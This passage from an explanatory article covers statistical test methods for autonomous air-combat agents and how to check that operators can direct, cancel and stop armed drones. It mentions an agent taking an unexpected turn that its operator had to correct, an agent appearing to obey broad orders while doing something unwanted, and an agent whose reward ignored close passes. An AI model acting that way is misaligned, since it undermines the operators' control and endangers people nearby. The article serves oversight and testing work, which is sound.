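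The formula assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure. Flight test points usually differ, and a team that mixes them gets a bound on the average failure rate over the mix it flew. Suppose 95 of 100 clean engagements began with the agent behind its opponent and five began head on. The 2.95% bound applies to that mix. For head-on starts alone, the five clean trials support a bound of only 45%. If most fights in service begin head on, the 2.95% figure is badly misleading.

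The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Engagements within one flight share an aircraft, a crew, the weather and any sensor fault, so if one goes wrong, the others are more likely to go wrong too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several reasons why software failures tend to cluster. The inputs that cause failures are often close together, so a program that receives one is likely to receive more. A first failure can corrupt the program's internal state and so lead to more failures. Operating conditions can also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into worsening turbulence.

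A common approximation reduces the number of trials to an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of engagements in each flight, and ρ measures how closely their results are related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For 100 clean engagements spread evenly over ten flights:

| ρ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
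|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.95% |
| 0.3 | 27 | 10.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 25.9% |

A team that has seen no failures cannot use them to estimate ρ, but it can get a rough idea of ρ from other measurements. If the closest distances in the engagements were all large on Tuesday's flight and all small on Wednesday's, the engagements within each flight were probably related.

Salako and Zhao found that assuming that tests are independent can make supposedly cautious claims too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. One likely reason is that an isolated failure is evidence against clustering, while an unbroken run of successes may only mean that the tests kept repeating the same easy situation. They also found that confidence is very sensitive to failures, with each additional one requiring significantly more testing.

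### What a software change does to earlier evidence

The X-62A team made 100,000 lines of software changes, so it is unclear how many of its 21 flights tested the same agent. If every flight carried a different agent, each agent flew only once, and even if it flew without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate per flight would be 95%. If all 21 flights tested one agent without a failure, the bound would be 13.3%. Kohler does not say how many of the changes affected how the agents flew, but some may not have, so the right figure for any particular agent is probably between these two.

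*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that test results can support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. It also discusses reliability growth models, which fit a trend to the failures of successive versions. Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of records of human drivers taking over from Waymo's self-driving cars. But an update can make software worse even when the trend is improving, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends some road testing of every version. For machine-learning components, it says data from earlier versions is probably unusable, because engineers cannot explain the models well enough to know what has changed.

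That seems right for a retrained agent but too strict for every update. If engineers change only the format of a maintenance log, and tests confirm that the agent still produces the same commands on time from the same inputs, the earlier flights are still good evidence. A small retraining is harder to judge. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI also lists rapid configuration changes as an obstacle to generalising from particular tests.

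Fixing a fault can also distort the count. Suppose an agent fails twice in 50 engagements, the developer retrains it, and the new version completes 50 without a failure. Only the last 50 engagements tested the new version, and they support a bound of 5.8%. Crossing out the two failures as "fixed" and reporting 98 successes and no failures would wrongly lower the bound to 3.0%. Retraining may also have introduced a new fault in conditions the old agent handled well. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) therefore calls for testing retrained models under both the previous conditions and the newly observed ones.

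### Planning the flights as an experiment

In a designed experiment, the team chooses a set of conditions that lets every flight answer several questions. Suppose it wants to know how the agent's closest distance from its opponent depends on height, starting position and how hard the opponent turns. With two settings for each, there are eight combinations. The team could fly only these four, with invented results:

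| Height | Starting position | Opponent's turn | Average closest distance (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | In front | Hard | 540 |
| Low | Behind | Gentle | 900 |
| High | Behind | Hard | 900 |
| High | In front | Gentle | 900 |

Each setting appears in two of the four combinations. If the team flies each combination six times, it can use all 24 engagements for every comparison: 12 low against 12 high, and likewise 12 against 12 for starting position and for the opponent's turn. If it instead changed one setting at a time from a standard combination, 24 engagements would give it only six against six for each comparison.

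The saving depends on the assumption that each setting has a separate effect. In the table, low height, a front start and a hard turn each seem to reduce the average distance by 180 feet. But suppose the real cause is the combination of low height and a hard turn, and the starting position makes no difference. The team can check by flying a combination it left out. For a low engagement with a start from behind and a hard turn, the team would predict 720 feet from its results. If the agent averages 540, the assumption was wrong, and the distance is shorter than predicted, which is more dangerous.

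This check is especially important for learned agents. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) studied experimental design for testing AI, along with combinatorial coverage, which measures how many of the possible combinations of settings the tests include. High coverage helps a team find combinations that cause problems, but only among the settings the team thought to list.

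Earlier results can help the team choose the combinations and the number of flights. The National Academies recommend this in an example based on the operational test of the army's Stryker armoured vehicle. If simulation suggests that the agent has trouble only at low height, for instance, the team can fly more engagements there and fewer elsewhere.

### Measuring distances instead of counting passes

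The margins that the team has already calculated for each rule can also reduce the number of flights it needs.

Suppose the agent's closest distances in 20 independent engagements average 950 feet, with a standard deviation of 100 feet. If the team counts only passes and failures, 20 clean engagements let it conclude with 95% confidence that the breach rate is no more than 13.9%. But the average is 4.5 standard deviations above the 500-foot limit. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 4.3 standard deviations is enough, with 20 engagements, to show with the same confidence that no more than 1 engagement in 1,000 will be under the limit. Showing this by counting only passes and failures would take 2,995 clean engagements.

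Nearly all of that improvement comes from assuming that passing distances follow a bell curve, which they may not if the agent chooses among manoeuvres. For example, an agent might usually pass at about 950 feet but choose a different turn in 1 of every 200 engagements and pass at 400 feet. Its breach rate would be five times the limit, but a test of 20 engagements would have about a 90% chance of including none of those turns, and its data would then look excellent. The JPL report warns that using an assumed distribution to predict extreme results "may be grossly misleading", even when a small sample seems to fit it.

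A single flown pass at 400 feet would show the mistake, since it would be 5.5 standard deviations below the average, but the team should check the model before that happens. Wilson and Fronczyk (2016), in *Bayesian Reliability*, recommend generating artificial data from the fitted model and checking whether they resemble the real data. For separation, the team should compare the smallest distances most closely. It can also look at thousands of simulated fights, where a second group of passes around 400 feet would be easy to see.

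A team that measures distances can also share information between related conditions. Wilson and Fronczyk give the example of a winged torpedo that two types of helicopter and three types of aeroplane can drop. They let each type have its own average miss distance, but assume that the averages are similar and the scatter is the same, so drops from one type improve the estimates for the others. A test team could treat an agent's starting positions the same way. If the distances recorded for one starting position scatter much more widely than the rest, that position needs its own analysis.

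### Adding simulation and earlier versions

The team can use Bayesian statistics to combine new flight results with older evidence. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what it believes about the failure rate before the new tests, and then updates the prior with the new results. Deciding how much the older evidence should count is the difficult part.

Suppose a new version of an agent has flown 100 independent engagements without a failure, and the team also has 1,000 clean engagements from simulation or from an earlier version. If n is the number of new trials, m the number of old ones and w the weight the team gives each old trial, and if the team otherwise considers every failure rate equally likely at the start, the 95% upper bound is

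$$p_U = 1-0.05^{1/(n+wm+1)}$$

| Weight of each old trial | Old trials counted | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 100 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.27% |

The flights are the same in every row, so the difference between 2.9% and 0.27% comes entirely from the team's judgment that the old trials are relevant. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, guidance from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says the weight given to earlier data should depend on how relevant they are. It also tells teams to state in the test plan how they will use such data, to check how much the answer changes under other assumptions, and to avoid priors so strong that the new tests could barely change the result.

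Wilson and Fronczyk use invented data to show the effect of giving earlier tests less weight. In their example, a guided bomb fails to detonate in 2 of 14 tests. Based on these tests alone, the 95% interval for its reliability is 60% to 96%. They then add an earlier, fairly realistic series with 3 failures in 17 tests, but count it as only seven tests. The interval narrows slightly, to 67% to 96%. In another version, the earlier series had 9 failures in 17 tests and was less relevant, so they count it as three tests. The interval is then 57% to 94%. Giving old data less weight keeps it from overwhelming new data, but also limits how many new tests it can replace.

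If the team gave the old trials the wrong weight, the new results would conflict with them. If it counted all 1,000 old trials in full, it would put the chance of three or more failures in the next 100 engagements below 1 in 1,000. Three failures would therefore be a strong sign that the old trials do not describe the new agent. A smaller conflict is easier to miss, and 100 flights without a failure cannot confirm that the old trials deserved full weight. Simulated trials also deserve weight only where the team has validated the simulator against real flights.

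Assessors who cannot justify one particular prior can use conservative Bayesian inference. They state a few beliefs they can defend, consider every prior that fits them, and report the most pessimistic result. Salako and Muhammad (2025) use this approach in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* to find the lowest justifiable probability that a program will run without failure.

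Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply it to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. For each season, they also assume 80% confidence that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. By their calculation, those 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 new summer ones.

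That is a modest saving, and it applies to a car whose software stays the same. The paper leaves software updates to future work. The belief that a retrained agent is no worse than the old version would be harder to defend, since that is often what the test is supposed to establish. If the new version fails more often in matched simulations, the belief was probably wrong.

Military testers have been slow to combine evidence in this way. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Improving Reliability Estimates*, the National Academies recommended in 1998, 2004 and 2015 that testers use data from several test periods, but nearly every published analysis of a major weapon's reliability used only the last period. The usual reason was that the last period tested the most representative version of the system. Wilson combined developmental and operational results for the Stryker because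 a single test can rarely verify a demanding requirement. The reason for using only the last period is much stronger for an AI pilot than for the Stryker, because a retrained agent may change more between test periods than an armoured vehicle does.

### Stopping when the results are clear

A conventional test plan fixes the number of trials in advance. In sequential testing, the team checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as they are clear enough. According to *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2*, the method suits tests in which each trial is a distinct success or failure, and contractors have used it to show that equipment meets military reliability requirements.

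Suppose a team wants to accept an agent that fails 1% of the time and reject one that fails 10% of the time, with about a 5% chance of either mistake. After each trial, it updates a score that compares how well the two failure rates explain the results so far:

$$S = (\text{failures})\times\ln\frac{0.10}{0.01} + (\text{successes})\times\ln\frac{0.90}{0.99}$$

Each failure adds about 2.30 to the score, and each success subtracts about 0.095. The team accepts the agent if the score falls to −2.94, rejects it if the score rises to 2.94, and otherwise keeps testing.

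An agent with no failures would pass after 31 trials. An agent with one failure would pass after 57, but one with two failures in the first 19 trials would be rejected. A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need 61 trials and allow two failures. The sequential test therefore saves the most flights when the agent is clearly good or clearly bad.

The saving depends on independent trials, a constant failure rate and a stopping rule that the team follows. A team that keeps flying until the record looks good will accept too many bad agents. The team can check the first two conditions by plotting failures in the order they occurred. Failures that bunch together in one flight suggest that the trials are not independent, and a sudden change in the failure rate after a software update suggests that the count should start again.

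Sequential testing also conflicts with build-up, because a team that flies the safest test points first could reach 31 clean trials before it gets to the difficult ones. The team should finish the build-up first, then fly the sequential test with points from across the whole envelope in random order.

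## Testing whether people can direct and stop the aircraft

The calculations so far have counted the agent's failures as if it flew alone. In service, an operator will give it orders, and a test team has to find out whether that person is in command. The operator must understand what the aircraft will do, give orders that its software interprets correctly, notice in time when it departs from them, and be able to stop it. Even if the aircraft obeys every order within a second, the operator can't control it without noticing when it needs one.

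### Measuring control

| What human command requires | Measure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator understands what the aircraft will do | Share of correct predictions | Pause a simulation and ask the operator to write down the aircraft's next action |
| The aircraft interprets orders correctly | Misread orders as a share of those received | Have the operator record the intended result before sending each order |
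| The operator notices a departure in time | Time to notice, missed departures and false alarms | Insert faults at moments the operator does not know about |
| The operator can stop the aircraft | Time to comply and share of stop orders obeyed | Send unannounced stop orders during demanding tasks |
| The aircraft stays within its limits without a data link | Departures from the planned lost-link action | Cut or degrade the link in each phase of the mission |

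To test whether operators can predict what the agent will do, the team should pause the simulation just before the agent has to make a choice. Otherwise, if an aircraft flies straight 90% of the time, an operator who always predicts "straight" will be right 90% of the time without understanding how the agent behaves.

Misread orders are harder to count, because an order can have several reasonable readings. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes a drone that is patrolling an area when one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but an agent may cut the corner to cover more ground instead of flying along the boundary. Cutting the corner is a good response if the operator wanted to search as much of the area as possible, but a misread order if the operator wanted a predictable route. Testers can tell which it was only if the operator wrote down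 the intention beforehand. They should also separate orders the software misinterpreted from orders that never arrived and cases where the operator pressed the wrong button, since each needs a different fix.

The time needed to stop an aircraft has several parts:

$$t_{\text{stop}} = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{comply}}$$

Suppose the operator takes 3 seconds to notice a problem and 1 second to decide what to do, the order takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, and the aircraft takes another 1.5 seconds to start turning away. At 700 feet per second, it travels 4,200 feet in those 6 seconds. The plan for the imagined gunfight allowed 3 seconds from the order to the start of the turn, so this aircraft would pass with 2 seconds, even though the whole process took 6. A better alarm might save 2 seconds by helping the operator notice the problem sooner, while a faster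 radio could save at most 0.5 seconds.

Faults are especially hard to notice in an agent because its behaviour can be what Search, the first air force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, calls "both correct and unexpected". He argues that operators trained to treat every surprise as a malfunction will reject the agent's best ideas. A test should therefore include surprising but correct manoeuvres as well as faults. Otherwise, an operator could get a perfect score by stopping the aircraft whenever it did something unusual.

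Search also gives a rare public account of an operator correcting one of these agents. On the first live flight of the drones' shared autonomy software, the agent had to hold a height and speed inside a mapped area and work out which way to turn. It made what he calls an inappropriate turn, so he ordered it onto a heading the team had planned in advance, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision. Having the heading ready presumably helped him decide faster. But he had an expert on call and only one simple task to watch, and he does not say how quickly he noticed the turn.

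The team also has to define "stop", because an aircraft can't simply halt in the air. The operator may want it to break off an attack, fly a safe heading or hand control to a simpler autopilot. Testers should try each of these, including when the agent's software has frozen.

### When the data link fails

Search notes that conventional aircraft follow a fixed set of approved actions when they lose contact, so people know in advance what they will do. Designers could give an agent the same kind of script or let it carry on with its mission. If the script sends every drone home, an enemy can defeat a whole formation with a jammer. If the drones carry on, nobody can recall an armed aircraft that has made a mistake.

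A sensible compromise would depend on the task. A drone that loses contact might be allowed to finish a search for enemy radars but never to begin an attack. Directive 3000.09 takes a similar approach, since an aircraft that cannot reach its operator for further input must break off an engagement that exceeds its limits.

Testers should cut the link during transit, on patrol, in formation and just after the operator authorises an attack. They should record how soon the aircraft detects the loss, whether it follows the planned action, and whether it accepts orders when the link returns. They should also check that it discards old orders, because an attack order that arrives two minutes late could send the aircraft after a target since identified as friendly.

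Partial link failures deserve as much attention as complete ones. Suppose the aircraft declares the link lost after five seconds without a signal, and jamming blocks the signal for four seconds out of every ten. The aircraft will never declare the link lost, but about 40% of the orders that an operator sends only once will fail to arrive. A one-way failure can also mislead the operator, whose display may look normal while the aircraft receives nothing.

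The published accounts of the 2026 flights do not appear to include any lost-link test results. After the October demonstration, Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* listed electronic interference and interrupted communications among the conditions the air force still needed to examine.

### The February flights

In February 2026, both Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototypes flew with mission software from outside companies. This software determines how to carry out an operator's orders, while separate flight software handles basic flying and safety. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents the flights mainly as proof that one company's software can run on another's aircraft. It would be unfair to expect a full study of human control from such integration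 tests.

The YFQ-42A carried software from Collins Aerospace. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), an operator on the ground sent it various commands for more than four hours, and it executed them "with high accuracy". The company does not say what it counted as accurate. It could mean that the aircraft flew precisely, for example by holding every ordered height to within 50 feet, or that it understood every order. The company also does not say how many commands the operator sent. If the aircraft misread none of 20 independent commands, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misreading would be 13.9%. With 200 commands, it would be 1.5%.

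Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that the company's Hivemind software completed all the required test points, including "mid-mission updates". Accepting new instructions in flight is an important part of control, but the company doesn't say how many updates there were or how quickly the software responded.

On 24 February, the same aircraft ran Hivemind, then switched in the air to Anduril's own mission software and repeated the same test points, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. This design is well suited to comparing how two programs interpret identical orders, because the aircraft, the weather and the tasks barely change, but no such comparison appears to be public. When an aircraft can switch programs, an operator who has learned how one responds to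 "patrol here" may be wrong about the other, so testers need to repeat the prediction test with each program, and the display must make clear which one is flying.

An F-22 pilot also directed a drone that month, an MQ-20 Avenger, which is an older General Atomics jet that stands in for the newer ones. The pilot changed the drone's waypoints and had it fly patrols, tactical manoeuvres and simulated engagements, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

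In a similar test in October 2025, the pilot had used a tablet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, citing The War Zone, reports that a General Atomics vice president admitted that it is hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. The February test used software on the F-22 and a different interface, and SlashGear calls the result more seamless. A tester would also want to know how long the pilot looked away from the outside world, and whether the pilot flew the F-22 worse while directing the drone.

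### From test pilots to fighter pilots

Operators who helped to develop an agent may control it better than those who didn't, because they know how it tends to behave. The U.S. Air Force has begun to address this. Its *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards in which members of an operational unit ran every sortie without engineers or test pilots at the controls. These were the right people to measure, but the announcement describes progress on procedures and logistics and gives no results on how well they controlled the aircraft. In August, the air force evaluated portable ground control stations for physical mobility and software agility, but its summary does not mention operators' errors or workload.

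A YFQ-42A was destroyed shortly after take-off on 6 April. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Switching off the mission software would probably not have saved the aircraft. The company does not mention whether the operator noticed the problem, tried to intervene or had time to do so. An investigation of human control would begin with those questions, so a test team should also record the answers, even if nobody could have reacted quickly enough.

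D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, explains that crewed fighters flew beside both types of drone over the summer but did not control them. In the early October demonstration, an F-22 pilot controlled a single YFQ-44A by giving it broad tactical orders. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the air force will use the data for software integration and developmental testing.

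The demonstration showed that a pilot flying one fighter can send orders to another aircraft and get a response in real time, which is an advance on control by a ground operator who has nothing else to fly. But the air force has not published how many orders the pilot gave, how many the software misread, how long it took to comply, or how heavy the pilot's workload was. It also has not said whether the pilot ever ordered the drone to stop or lost contact with it. These figures matter more because the orders were broad. An aircraft told to "protect this area" could respond correctly in many ways, so it could appear to obey while doing something the pilot did not want, whereas "turn to heading 090" has one correct response that anyone watching can check.

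A test with one drone also reveals little about several. Search says that he could control only one aircraft if he had to land it with a joystick, but potentially hundreds if they were patrolling fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage one command every five minutes. If N aircraft each need an order every T seconds, and each order takes a seconds of attention, the share of the pilot's time that they consume is

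$$U = \frac{Na}{T}$$

If each drone needs an order every 60 seconds and each order takes 10 seconds of the pilot's attention, one drone takes 17% of the pilot's time and four take 67%. Six would leave no time to fly the fighter. Orders would start to arrive late with well under six drones, because problems do not occur at even intervals. The team should repeat its measurements with one, two and four drones, and with the pilot under attack.

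### Trust and trustworthiness

A commander needs to leave an agent alone where it performs well and intervene where it does not. Some programmes ask operators how much they trust an agent, but their answers do not show whether the agent is trustworthy.

A team can measure this by giving operators situations in which it knows whether the agent is right. In this invented example, the agent is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20:

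| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened when the agent was wrong (20 cases) | 18 | 4 |
| Left the agent alone when it was right (80 cases) | 40 | 78 |
| Correct decisions overall | 58% | 82% |

Operator B has the better overall score but missed 16 of the 20 faults. An operator who never intervened would score 80%. The team should therefore report the first two rows separately and judge them by the harm involved. Operator A is much safer if the faults were near-collisions, but A's 40 needless interventions are the bigger problem if the faults were harmless detours.

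*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines how trust changes during a flight. It draws on some 200 hours of data that the Canadian company Ribbit collected between 2021 and 2023 while testing autonomous flight in a light two-seat aeroplane. Three test engineers and two test pilots reviewed cockpit videos and instrument readings. They then estimated how much they had trusted the system at each stage, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much trust the task had required. People took over when the task required more trust than they had in the system.

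The required level was highest during landing. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the disconnect switch. In cruise, the system always beat the test pilot on ride comfort and precision, and trust in it slowly grew.

In two of the findings, people relied on the system less than its performance justified. Pilots sometimes took over while taxiing because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they would have, though the engineers saw it working as designed. In tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft, pilots accepted larger motions when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

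These results are weak measurements, though they are useful for designing a better study. Nobody recorded trust during the flights. The five participants had flown the original tests, so they already knew how each flight had ended when they rated it. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit. The aircraft flew gently and had no opponent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their models cannot yet predict trust in detail and call for experiments with repeatable manoeuvres. The position of the pilot's hand is probably better evidence than the ratings because a camera recorded it at the time.

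Air Combat Evolution, the programme behind the X-62A dogfights, should have produced better data. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the programme aims to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because calibrating a pilot's trust in a bad agent means reducing that trust. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that the contractor SoarTech planned to avoid this conflict by recording the pilot's trust and the software's trustworthiness separately, then adjusting the pilot's trust to match.

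The most relevant published result comes from Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which the programme partly funded. Task performance and trust rose, and mental workload fell, when they added a system that calibrated pilots' attention. The improvement in performance is the most encouraging of these results, because more trust is good only if the agent was trustworthy. No trust scores from the X-62A dogfights appear to be public.

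Another approach is to score drones on how natural and comfortable pilots find their flying, as *Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024) proposes. It suggests validating the scores with military pilots in simulated combat. Comfort matters when two aircraft fly in formation. However, a naturalness score would penalise actions that are surprising but correct, which Search values. The taxiing pilots also found good driving unsatisfactory because it was not how they drove. A team could use such scores to explain why operators intervened, but not to decide whether the interventions were justified.

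### Whether people can intervene in time

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, accepted in December 2023 that people could supervise an AI, but said that in fast combat "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose", as DefenseScoop reports. He reasoned that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, while an AI needs a microsecond.

The microsecond figure is an exaggeration. The AlphaDogfight agent sent a command every 20,000 microseconds, and a jet takes just as long to respond to software as to a pilot. Software still gains a few tenths of a second on every decision, which matters a great deal when two jets are 2,000 feet apart and closing. It matters much less at long range. Two jets 40 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour would take about 138 seconds to meet, and an operator who spent five seconds deciding whether to attack would use less than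 4% of that time. Kendall's claim therefore probably holds for steering in a gunfight but not for many of the decisions that come before one.

Testing Kendall's claim requires matched fights under three different rules: nobody may intervene, a supervisor may override the agent, or the supervisor must approve each manoeuvre. The team should count both wins and rule breaches. Suppose that allowing overrides reduces wins from 60 in 100 fights to 52, and breaches of the 500-foot rule from nine to one. The supervisor would have made the agent less effective, as Kendall predicted, but would have prevented eight dangerous passes. Repeating the fights from longer starting distances would show the distance at which intervention stops reducing wins.

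The other view is that people must decide what the agent may do before the fight becomes too fast to control. The U.S. Air Force partly takes this approach with its drones. According to its *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. But General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the July test showed that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Search would extend the idea with a manual that sets out how much freedom to give an agent for each task, based on the measured probability that the agent performs the task well and how much attention its operator can spare.

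When commanders authorise attacks in advance, their judgment depends on how well they understand what their limits allow. A team can test this by asking commanders to set an area, a time and a type of target, then running the agent in simulation within those limits and showing them each attack it makes. If they would have refused 14 of 200 attacks, 7% were within the limits but unwanted. Tighter limits might prevent most of those, while making the agent somewhat less effective. Search warns that a service unwilling to give agents any latitude would do better to buy ordinary remotely controlled drones or missiles.

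To test the air force's claim that the operator keeps command "at all times", the team should also record how long before firing each authorisation was given, and the last moment at which an order to cancel still works. If the drone fires 90 seconds after a pilot authorises an attack, and the software stops accepting cancellations 10 seconds before firing, a pilot who sees an airliner enter the area at 85 seconds cannot stop the attack. Testers should find the cut-off by sending cancellations later and later in the sequence, and should repeat the runs with a degraded link, which makes the pilot's last chance to cancel even earlier.

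## Judging the whole record and deciding what comes next

By the end of a test campaign, the test team has separate results for mission effectiveness, reliability, compliance with rules and human command. Someone must then decide whether the agent moves on to harder tests, enters service or goes back to its developer.

### Comparing two agents

In this invented example, two agents each fly 100 mock engagements from the same starts against the same opponents. Agent C wins 80 and breaks the 500-foot separation rule in four. Agent D wins 65 and never breaks it. The easiest way to choose between them is a weighted total, here with equal weights:

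| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements won | 80% | 65% |
| Engagements without a violation | 96% | 100% |
| Weighted total | 88 | 82.5 |

Agent C comes out ahead with a score of 88, but a reader who saw only that score would not know about its four close passes. An agent that won 92 engagements and broke the rule in 16 would also score 88. Agent D would take the lead only if rule-keeping carried more than about 79% of the weight.

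Any set of weights determines how many extra wins offset one violation. Agent C has 15 more wins than Agent D but also four more violations, so a team that prefers C has accepted one dangerous pass for every 3.75 extra wins. The team might not have agreed to that trade if someone had proposed it openly.

Setting a minimum for each measure prevents a high win rate from making up for violations. If the plan requires a win rate of at least 60% and no violations in flight, Agent D passes and Agent C fails, however many fights C wins. If the plan also requires the agent to match human pilots, who win 70% from the same starting conditions, neither agent passes. A weighted total would still rank one of them first, so it is more useful for ranking agents that have already met every minimum.

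Thresholds can also exaggerate the small difference between a result just above the line and one just below it. Agent D's 65 wins put it above the 60% threshold, but its true win rate could be as low as about 56%. The team should decide before the flights whether the threshold applies to the observed rate or to this lower bound.

Neither agent's record proves that its violation rate is very low. Agent D's rate could still be nearly 3%, and Agent C's is probably between 1.4% and 8.9%. If both agents broke the rule equally often, all four violations would fall to the same agent about 12% of the time. If both were equally likely to win, a gap of 15 wins would arise by luck only 2% or 3% of the time. The team can therefore be fairly confident that C wins more often, but only moderately confident that D is safer.

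The team should also check whether breaking the rule helped Agent C win. If C won all four of those fights, disqualifying those wins would still leave it with 76, well ahead of D. Its advantage would then come mostly from good flying within the rules, and its developer might be able to fix the fault without making it much less effective.

### The possible decisions

The team can recommend that the programme advance the agent, restrict its operating envelope, add protection, retrain it or stop.

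A decision to advance an agent should specify the next step. Agent D's record might justify flights against two opponents with a safety pilot aboard, but it would not justify arming the agent with real missiles.

Restricting the envelope makes sense when the failures have something in common. Suppose all four of Agent C's violations came in its 25 head-on starts. The programme could limit C to the other starts, where it flew 75 engagements without a violation. However, any agent will have a clean record once its testers exclude the conditions in which it failed. The team therefore needs a plausible reason for the limit, such as the higher closing speed in head-on fights, and needs to test the agent in new engagements within it. The limit also has to work in practice, because an opponent can turn towards the agent and create an unplanned head-on fight.

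A protective filter suits a fault that a simple system can detect, such as two jets getting too close. It is much less suitable for an agent that mistakes airliners for bombers, because the filter would have to recognise aircraft better than the agent does. After adding a filter, the team has to measure the win rate again.

Retraining is the natural choice when the developer knows the cause, such as a reward with no penalty for close passes. However, Agent C's 80 wins would then be results for a version of the software that is no longer in use.

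Stopping is reasonable when each fix creates a new fault, when nobody can find the cause, or when simpler software does nearly as well. People find it hard to abandon something that has taken years, so the programme should write down in advance its reasons for stopping. One might be that the third retrained version still breaks the separation rule more than once in 1,000 simulated fights.

### What to retest after a change

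A change weakens the evidence for every claim that depended on the part that changed. An assurance case helps because it records those dependencies. The table gives a starting point.

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained agent | Accuracy of the instruments, and the aircraft model in conditions already flown | Simulated engagements across the envelope, timing on the flight computer, operators' predictions, and a sample of flights |
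| Update to other software on the aircraft | The agent's tactics, if the same inputs still produce the same commands on time | Recorded flights replayed through the old and new software, then the disconnect switch and data links |
| New or modified sensor | The agent's flying when its data are correct | Missed and false detections, delays, target identification, and behaviour when the sensor fails |
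| Different aircraft | The test methods, and perhaps some long-range tactics | Manoeuvres, simulator accuracy, protection systems, rule-keeping and the time needed to stop |

A sensor change can matter even when the agent stays the same. Suppose a new radar updates the opponent's position every half second, while the old one updated it every tenth of a second. If the jets are closing at 1,760 feet per second, the agent may now act on a position that is off by 880 feet instead of 176.

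Research agents' records are also weak evidence about the agents in other aircraft. In December 2024, Brigadier General Doug Wickert, then commander of the test wing at Edwards, said testers there were working with at least 12 agents. He did not expect the air force to use them directly in future programmes, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force leveraging AI flight experiments to inform future testing efforts*. Their purpose was to help the service learn how to test. The X-62A's clean record is therefore stronger evidence for the methods testers brought to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft than for the software those jets carry.

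A developer that updates an agent every day cannot repeat a whole test campaign each time. It can run a fixed set of simulated fights overnight, including every situation in which an earlier version failed, and fly a short check the next morning. Independent testers should keep some fights secret and replace them regularly, as with the test data in the Pentagon's manual.

### Evidence from aircraft in service

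Testing should continue after the aircraft enters service. A 2023 National Academies study called for instruments on fielded AI systems to monitor their performance over time. Even an agent with frozen software can perform worse because its opponents change their tactics.

An air force monitoring an agent should decide in advance when to act. If testers estimated one violation per 1,000 mock engagements, a fleet should have about two in its first 2,000. If that estimate were correct, six or more would occur less than 2% of the time, so the air force could set a rule to restrict the agent after the sixth. A single violation that nearly caused a collision should prompt an immediate review.

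A large fleet gathers this evidence quickly. If 500 aircraft each flew two mock engagements a week, they would complete 3,000 in three weeks. If none included a violation, that would be about enough to support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the violation rate. But if the true rate were 3%, those three weeks would include about 90 violations.

Service records are also a biased sample. Commanders will give an agent the jobs it does well, and crews may not report a close pass that caused no harm. Analysts should therefore check complete recordings of some uneventful flights too.

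### Who should judge

Like the developer, a programme office has an interest in the result, because it wants to keep its schedule. Neither should have the final word on whether the evidence is good enough. The judge needs to be independent of both and have enough expertise and access to data to disagree with them.

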